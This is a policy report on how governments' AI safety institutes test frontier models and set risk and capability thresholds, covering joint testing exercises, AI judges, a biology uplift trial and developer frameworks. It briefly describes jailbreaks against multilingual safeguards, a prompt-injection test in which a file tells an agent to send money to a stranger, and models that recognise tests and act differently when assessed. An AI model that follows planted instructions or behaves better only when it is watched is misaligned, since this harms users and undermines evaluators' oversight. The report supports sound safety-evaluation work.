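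Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a good performance out of the model. They may reword the instructions, supply worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that poor elicitation can miss some of a model's abilities and that tailoring the method too closely to one test can distort the estimate.

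The guide recommends scoring all answers in the same way but is more flexible about how evaluators obtain them. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. A team should therefore use the same prompt for every model if it wants to compare them under identical conditions, but adapt the prompt to each model if it wants to find the most each can do.

The final step depends on construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A model that finds passwords on practice machines may still fail against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. A model can also fail the test but be able to succeed against a real company, if the practice machines are faulty or the evaluators give it too little time.

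### The institutes' network

Government institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating the network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

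China is not a member of the network, which left it out at the start (Meinhardt and Webster, *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*). In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the other countries' institutes (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). It is doubtful whether the association could speak for the Chinese government on test results. At least seven ministries and agencies, as well as the army, have an interest in the subject, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still lacks an evaluator of frontier risks with clear powers.

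China may also prefer to work elsewhere. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, August 2026) describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If China succeeds, two groups of governments could use separate test methods, with the leading developers divided between them.

### What the joint exercises found

Members of the network have published three joint testing exercises. The third had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cyberattacks.

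| Exercise | Models | Tests | Choices that affected the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Software for reading answers, limits on length, prompts |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages, five kinds of harm | Human or AI judge, quality of translation |
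| July 2025, fraud and leaks | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Human or AI judge, realism of tools, reading of ambiguous tasks |
| July 2025, cyberattacks | Two unnamed open models | 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from Intercode | Choice of benchmark and, for one model, randomness of output |

#### One model and three scores

In the first exercise, teams from the United States, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team recorded 96.4% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

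The teams then exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that they traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could produce while reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction. Without the exchange, officials might have attributed a software problem to the model itself.

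The teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and their scores differed as a result. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's simpler instructions and 73.3 with Britain's. The American and British teams put their margins of error at 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. If a rule had applied to models scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered it.

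The teams knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models, and neither test concerned anything dangerous. The exercise is therefore useful mainly as evidence about testing procedure. Margins of error describe the uncertainty within one team's method and may not cover the difference between two teams' methods.

#### Safety in ten languages

In February 2025, the institutes tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore ran the tests, and members had their own speakers of each language judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaking attempts were the most likely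 to succeed.

The institutes also had another AI model judge the same answers. In six of the ten languages it disagreed with the human judges more than 5% of the time, rising to 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The usual cause was that the AI judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Disagreement in Japanese was larger than the 11-point gap between the two tested models' average scores, so an institute that relied on the AI judge alone could rank the models wrongly.

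Translation can also change what a question tests. One prompt asked for help that would infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluators, who were assessing the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping would have been legal there. For this kind of harm, two governments may need different marking schemes even if they give the same prompt to the same model. The problem is smaller for biological weapons, which almost every country prohibits.

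#### Agents that act on their own

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents that could use tools. In the strand on fraud and leaks, an agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send its user's money to a stranger. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

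These figures reflect more than harmful behaviour, because the evaluators also failed agents for refusing harmless requests and, in some cases, for using their tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such errors. A more competent agent might therefore pass more tests without being more cautious, or do more damage when it follows a harmful instruction.

AI judges were less reliable here than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with human evaluators on about 23% of cases on average and the other on about 28%. They tended to be more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

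For the cyber strand, teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, a set of generally easier ones. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model solved more than half of the Intercode tasks within 125,000 tokens, while neither model solved much more than 5% of the Cybench tasks within 150,000. Evaluators who used only Intercode would have formed a very different impression of the same model from those who used only Cybench.

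Changing the agents' instructions, removing one of their tools, or doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, reduced the success of one of the two models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that a low token limit could hide the abilities of more capable models. It also reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

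The number of attempts at each task also mattered. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model was inconsistent in the same way on 39. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts would have been a reasonable common minimum for these tests, but other models and tasks may need a different number.

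### From a test score to a laboratory

Even if every institute used identical methods, a benchmark would still measure what a model can do by itself. Governments worried about biological weapons also need to know about uplift, or how much a model helps a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the help, that tested this directly.

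The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and gave the other 76 the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

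The participants attempted five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

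Neither difference was statistically significant, although the result for growing cells came close. People with AI also progressed further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

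Leading models outperform experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between these scores and the trial results. One is that experts write most benchmark questions and know what to ask, whereas a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Models in the trial often gave incorrect DNA sequences, for example. The other is that some of the work is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

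The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed in both groups.

The trial's other limits could make its results overstate or understate the risk. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate, partly simplified tasks, so a real project would have been harder. But the models are now well over a year old. Participants did most of their work with models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case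 at the frontier.

The trial is nevertheless better evidence of uplift among novices than a benchmark score, because it measured what people achieved. But its results came out six months after the last session, whereas an institute can run an automated benchmark soon after it gets access to a model. A government may therefore overestimate the danger from novices if it relies on benchmarks, but waiting for trials may lead it to underestimate the danger from current models.

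### Tests that models recognise or outgrow

Evaluators assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption has become less reliable because models now recognise tests more often. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The joint exercise on agents produced small signs that agents could recognise a simulation. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, complied but added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven similar cases in English across the two agents. Unrealistic tools made the simulation much easier to recognise, but some agents seemed to recognise it without that clue.

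If an agent recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be biased either way. The agent may do something harmful because it treats the victim as fictional, or behave unusually well because it treats the test as an assessment. Two institutes could therefore get different results from the same model if one had built a more convincing environment. If both used the less convincing environment, their scores would agree but could still be wrong.

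Tests also become saturated, meaning the leading models all score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the institute has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023. Two of them are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. In 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had previously completed, in three of ten. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results do not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

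UK AISI had tested an earlier version of the same model and revised its estimate after testing the newer one. Two governments that publish results for "the same model" may therefore have tested different versions, so each needs to record which version it tested.

Forecasts have not lasted long either. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Negotiating a common test can easily take longer than these forecasts lasted, so governments would do better to agree on how to replace tests than to defend a particular one.

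### Who can run the tests and see the results

The joint exercises do not give every member the same testing experience. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role and found that in every exercise the leaders also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France and South Korea ran some in the exercise on agents. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, did not take part in the exercise on agents.

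Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise on agents, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring instruments. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the AI judges were least reliable, and it was the language in which the Kenyan evaluators were best placed to find mistakes. Canada was in a similar position, so income alone does not explain the division of work. The published documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger part. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

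Unreleased models are a harder problem because developers decide who may test them. UK AISI evaluated Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied had documented access to a proprietary model before release, or to its internal workings. The projects' findings could inform users and regulators but came too late to influence the models' release.

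Institutes that do have access may be unable to publish everything they learn. Details of a successful cyberattack could help criminals, and a developer's next model may learn the answers if the test questions appear online. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper in which the Canadian institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method and "selective disclosure" of the rest. Evaluators would withhold useful jailbreaking techniques, for example, and datasets on biological, chemical or cyber threats.

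That is a sensible compromise, but it weakens the usual scientific check, in which anyone can repeat the experiment. The United States has gone further towards secrecy. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for cyber evaluations, which remains voluntary and incomplete, according to Asia Society. Allies may be able to see classified results through secure channels. Other governments must trust the conclusions without seeing the results, and a rival government has little reason to do so.

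### Have governments assessed the same model?

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it performed well below the most recent leading models on cyber tests (CAISI, 2026). The assessment came out after the model's launch but before the planned release of its weights, which was useful because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But because the two institutes published a joint finding, outsiders cannot compare their separate results.

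Their estimates for open-weight models more generally are hard to compare. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that UK AISI had put the gap for open models at four to seven months. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because the American estimate is based on one model's combined score across a range of benchmarks, while the British one covers open models as a group. But a minister who read only the headlines could easily think that one institute was more worried than the other.

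Politics also affects which models governments test. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. This affects which weaknesses the public hears about, though it does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. Even if two allied governments assess a rival's model carefully, they will struggle to convince the rival of their findings unless its own experts can check them.

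The 2024 pilot is probably still the clearest published comparison of governments' separate results for the same model. It covered mathematics and reading, so no equally clear comparison exists for a dangerous capability.

### Common formats and standards

The guide that the network completed in July 2026 is its first agreed document on good practice. It covers how to define what to measure, choose a benchmark, run it and look for errors. Under the guide, evaluators should check AI judges against human ones on a sample of answers, look for signs that a model has trained on the test questions, and record every change they make to improve its performance. These steps would have prevented or exposed many of the differences found in the joint exercises.

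The guide covers only the use of existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results. The members have said they will pay particular attention to agents next. So far, they have agreed on good practice for the tests that are easiest to run, but decisions about dangerous capabilities depend heavily on the harder ones.

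Common reporting is at a similar stage. The members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, state the uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. At their meeting in San Diego in late 2025, participants could not agree on how flexible a report template should be. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026 promises a common evaluation framework and a standard format for non-sensitive findings, and also recognises that the network could help make results comparable (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

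Several sets of standards already overlap:

- The network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test itself is sound), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.
- AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' access, computing power, time and freedom to interpret the results.

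An evaluator could probably satisfy all three with one well-documented test, because each covers a different part of the work. AEF-1 would be the hardest for many institutes to meet, since it depends on what developers and other providers are willing to supply.

Mutual recognition would go further than common standards. One government would accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests, as some medicines regulators do with factory inspections. This would spare developers from giving ten institutes access to an unreleased model, and it would help countries that cannot afford their own tests. The Paris Declaration contains no such arrangement, and following the network's guide does not oblige a government to accept another's results.

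Governments could start with results that are easy to check. For an agreed test, one institute would publish the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring method, and a second institute would repeat a sample of the test. If the test is secret, the second institute would need secure access to the tasks and the model's full answers. Other governments could then accept the score as a measurement and still decide for themselves how dangerous the model is.

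## At what point is a capability or a risk too great?

Two governments looking at the same test result still need a limit before they can agree that a model is too dangerous. Most developers have set capability thresholds, which name the abilities that call for more safeguards. Starting from a risk threshold, which is a tolerable level of harm, is harder, but it gives a reason for setting the limit at a particular point.

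### From a tolerable harm to a limit on ability

A regulator could derive a limit in three steps:

1. choose a tolerable level of harm, stated as a probability and a severity;
2. model how AI could cause that harm, including who would attempt it, what now stops them and how much a model would help;
3. find the ability at which the estimated harm passes the tolerable level, and choose a test for that ability.

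Aviation regulators already take the first step. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that a failure preventing an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, that would be at most one such failure every ten years on average. Engineers can use this limit to calculate how reliable each part must be, because they know the parts and have decades of records. Participants in discussions around the 2025 Paris summit found it hard to set anything similar for frontier AI, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

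*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a form a risk threshold could take. For example, a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, since they limit the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

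A capability threshold derived from a poor estimate of risk will be a poor threshold. But a company that picks a threshold without an estimate is still making assumptions about harm, and nobody else can examine them. If two governments write their assumptions down, they can at least find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much harm to tolerate.

### A worked example

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put the thresholds of the leading developers on a common scale. For deliberate misuse, they use this formula:

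**expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success**

In this invented example, criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of a certain kind each year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A government decides that a new model must not add more than $150 million a year to the damage. Its experts agree that the model would raise the number of attempts to 15,000, but disagree on whether it would also make each attempt more likely to succeed.

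| | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | $200 million | – |
| With AI, same success rate | 15,000 | 2% | 300 | $300 million | $100 million |
| With AI, higher success rate | 15,000 | 3% | 450 | $450 million | $250 million |

The model stays within the limit if the success rate remains at 2% and exceeds it if the rate rises to 3%. The added harm reaches $150 million at about 2.3%, so the decision depends on a fraction of a percentage point.

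An experiment could hardly detect a difference as small as that between a 2% and a 3% success rate. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 3,800 attempts with AI and the same number without it. The laboratory trial of novices described in the previous section had 153 participants.

The way a company releases a model also matters. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a figure for exposure, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower when the company restricts access, and can be above 1 for open-weight models. If restricted access halved the exposure in the example, the added harm would fall from $250 million to $125 million, and the model would be within the limit even at the higher success rate. A government that set only a capability threshold would have to account for differences in release through the safeguards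 it required.

### Why few developers state a number

The estimates are poor partly because AI differs from the systems engineers usually assess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop with 22 experts. Assessors of nuclear plants and aircraft can list most of the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail or be misused in ways nobody has listed. The harm also depends on what attackers and defenders do, which no test of the model can measure.

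The estimates also depend on one another. An attacker who is good at getting into a network is probably good at moving around inside it, so treating the two probabilities as independent gives the wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume no such links. It is also becoming hard to establish how often attackers succeed without AI, because they increasingly use it in ways that leave no record.

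Developers describe the problem in similar terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls setting thresholds a challenging task in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), because the technology moves fast and its risks are still poorly understood. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that people may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

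Some figures exist, but they usually cover only one of the two parts of a risk threshold, severity and probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not state an acceptable probability of such harm.

Companies also have reasons to avoid setting a numerical limit on risk. A company would face an outcry if it called a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass deaths tolerable, but it could not show that it had met a limit of one in a billion. Vague wording avoids both problems and lets the company decide what the words mean after it has seen the test results.

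European rules may make this harder to sustain. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act calls for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk a company identifies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But a measurable threshold can be a capability threshold, so a company could comply without estimating a probability.

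### What experts thought in 2024

The largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), found more agreement about who should set thresholds than about where to set them. It asked 166 experts how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Not every expert answered every question.

| Statement | Mean score |
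|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numerical, or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
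| A model that exceeds a risk threshold may never be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The statement on compute scored 0.28, but opinions varied more on it than on any other statement. The experts largely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they moderately supported using it to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68).

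Expert opinion, the limits used in other industries and cost-benefit analysis each received lukewarm support (0.59 to 0.63) as ways to choose a tolerable level of risk. Opinion was neutral (−0.02) on inferring the level from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. These results give governments no clear recommendation for how to choose that level, which is the first step towards setting a limit.

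Respondents from companies often differed from the rest. They leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). They also opposed separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 against 0.52) and were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

Koessler and colleagues' central proposal, that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, scored −0.08 among company respondents and 0.70 among the others. Company support is especially important for this proposal because companies hold much of the information needed to estimate the risks. But only about 25 respondents, roughly a fifth of those who gave their sector, worked for companies, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

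The survey has other weaknesses. Most of the 379 people invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and more than 60% of those who gave a country lived in the United States, the UK or France. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may also have made thresholds seem more desirable to respondents. Schuett also co-wrote the paper that proposed the link between the two kinds of threshold.

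The answers date from September and October 2024, before most companies had published safety frameworks and seven months before Anthropic first treated a model as past a biological threshold. Companies have since had to decide what to do with models that reach their thresholds, so views on compute or on pausing development could well have changed, though views on principles, such as outside verification, may have changed little.

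By June 2025, some researchers thought AI had reached that point. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) noted that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the company's own early-warning level for cyberattacks. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds that included a margin of safety for what tests might miss.

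### How the leading developers word their thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's wording. Anthropic had already changed part of its text by the time their paper appeared in July 2026, so the table below uses Anthropic's policy of 8 July.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
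| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: replaces the rare specialists needed to develop new ones | Enough help to people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work itself |
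| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that models at its High capability level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while models at its Critical level could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Anthropic now presents its thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following all of those recommendations alone.

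Chinese companies have published less. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of November 2025 lists frameworks for five Western companies but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu AI. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings that call for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and "red lines" at which developers should suspend development or release. These resemble OpenAI's two levels, except that crossing a red line calls for more than better safeguards. The laboratory tested recent models that summer and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed red lines.

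### Cyberattacks: similar abilities, different consequences

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but a model can reach the first without reaching the second. OpenAI's level depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's on whether that ability would add enough harm. Better defences could therefore keep a model below Google DeepMind's threshold, but they would not lower its rating at OpenAI unless the tests changed.

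Two models from April 2026 show what happens when companies have different thresholds. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added the safeguards its framework required. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of one of the British institute's simulated attacks in two of ten attempts, compared with six for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but restricted access to its model anyway, a decision outsiders could not have predicted from its policy.

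Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum. Any model that completes the whole attack at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens, would trigger stronger safeguards. Both models would have triggered them. This rule is appealing because no model released before 2026 had ever completed the attack, so governments would not have to argue over whether the limit should be 5% or 10%.

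To avoid basing a decision on one lucky attempt, they required the lower end of the margin of error to be above zero. But with the method they chose, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time also has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, so two institutes could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Governments would need to set a larger number of attempts or require more than one success.

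The paper also estimates the damage in dollars. Starting from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, the researchers estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion. This figure ignores any help the model gives defenders, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. They compare the result with a limit of $1 billion and conclude that public access would far exceed it, while restricted access might or might not.

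A government could not enforce a $1 billion limit by tracking cybercrime damage, because the plausible range for existing damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion, a spread 900 times the limit. The rule about completing an attack is more useful, partly because it does not depend on dollar estimates.

### What it means to reach a threshold

OpenAI's Critical level was still untested when Anterola and colleagues wrote, but that changed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and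 develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Between those two dates, OpenAI treated its threshold as reached once it could no longer rule out the ability. Anthropic had done the same for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as had OpenAI with GPT-5 later that year. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it lowers the threshold in practice. A company that waits for proof will act later than one that acts on doubt, even if their thresholds are worded identically. Two governments that adopted a common threshold would therefore also have to agree on who must prove that a model is above or below it.

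### Biological weapons: similar words and no number

The three companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons all describe substantial help for people without great expertise or resources. Governments could probably agree on similar wording quickly, but they would then have to decide whether a given model meets that threshold.

Anthropic's experience suggests that this would be hard. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026, the company found its lower threshold too loosely worded to judge with confidence whether a model had passed it. Read literally, its upper threshold covered help that "many models already" gave, although Anthropic did not think those models posed the danger it had in mind. The company changed the upper threshold in May to track that danger better, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded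 team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This is more specific, but testers still need a way to show that a model can replace such a person.

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the words with a number but concluded that there was too little evidence. Their formula uses the number of attempted attacks, the success rate and the typical number of casualties. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can measure any of these reliably. Experts can estimate them, but there are too few past attacks to check the estimates against.

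An attack would also have several stages, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 2% chance of producing a working weapon. The overall chance is 0.1%. A model that made the planning perfect would only double it, to 0.2%. A model that raised the chance of producing a working weapon from 2% to 20% would multiply the overall chance by ten, to 1%.

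Most existing tests cover planning and knowledge, where the leading models already score close to the maximum. Few good tests cover the physical and practical stages, which may also become easier as AI improves the design of biological agents and automates laboratory work. An attacker who fails to obtain materials one way may try another, so a calculation based on a single route understates the risk.

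Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written plans as people without it, and people using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Both results were just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so possibly none of these differences is real, and whether a model crossed a threshold of exactly 2 would have depended mostly on chance.

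Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a future threshold might look like. A model would cross it if experts' estimates, after allowing for uncertainty, showed that the model raised the chance of a successful attack by some agreed factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the stages of an attack that now hold attackers back. Nobody has yet collected the estimates this would require.

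### Automated AI research: measuring speed

Automated research poses an indirect danger, because AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems until safeguards and human oversight no longer keep pace. All three developers base their thresholds at least partly on how fast AI is improving, which makes the thresholds easier to compare.

Anterola and colleagues show that two of these thresholds match if OpenAI's "several months" means three. A year at twice the normal speed produces 12 extra months of progress, and so do three months at five times the normal speed, since each of those months adds four extra months of progress. They propose the second threshold as a common minimum, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks.

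They then applied it to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November, 134 days earlier. Scores rose by about 44 points a year between those two models, compared with about 16 points a year between two Anthropic models from 2024 and early 2025. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

Progress was still more than twice as fast as before, which resembles Anthropic's own threshold, but over 134 days this amounted to about seven months of extra progress rather than 12. Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Extra computing power could produce the same scores. The company has since made the comparison stricter and now requires progress to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI.

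The biggest weakness of a threshold based on speed is that it reacts late. The scores measure how quickly a company built its latest model, so they don't capture any help that model gives in building the next one. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. Anterola and colleagues accept that the threshold is a minimum. Governments that wanted advance warning would need to know which models companies are using before release.

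### What the law calls a catastrophe

Some American state laws set numerical thresholds for severity. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. These thresholds are far below the harms some developers have in mind.

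| Source | Harm it describes |
|---|---|
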